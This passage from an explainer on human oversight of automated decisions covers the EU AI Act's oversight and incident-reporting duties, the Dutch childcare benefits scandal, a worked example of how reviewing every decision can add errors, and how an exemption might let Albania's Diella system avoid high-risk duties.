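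The European Union's AI Act puts a person closer to the decision by requiring that systems it classes as high-risk be designed so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also provides fire-alarm oversight by making firms report serious incidents and giving some affected people a right to an explanation. The high-risk duties were to start applying in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

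Human reviewers don't always get the information they need to overrule a system. The Dutch tax authority used a model to flag risky-looking childcare benefit claims, and foreign nationality counted against the claimant. An official then reviewed each flagged claim by hand but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, was not told why the model had given it a high score. Brojka cites Dutch cases in which the authorities eventually understood the discrimination and removed the system, though by then the families had suffered great harm.

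Human review can make decisions worse once the system improves. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 2 per cent of the right ones. She removes 30 errors and adds 19, so the total falls from 50 to 39. If a better system gets only 10 wrong and the reviewer is no better than before, she removes 6 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to 24. Her review is then worth having only if the errors she catches do, on average, more than three times as much harm as the ones she causes. That may well be true if she is there to stop a rare disaster, but then she should intervene rarely, and requiring her to approve every decision is a poor way to use her.

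Brojka explains that the Act's exemptions might keep a procurement system out of the high-risk category if it only prepares work that a person later reviews. Diella's planned role would arguably qualify if Albania were already an EU member. Because a person reviews its work, the system would then avoid the duties meant to make that review effective.
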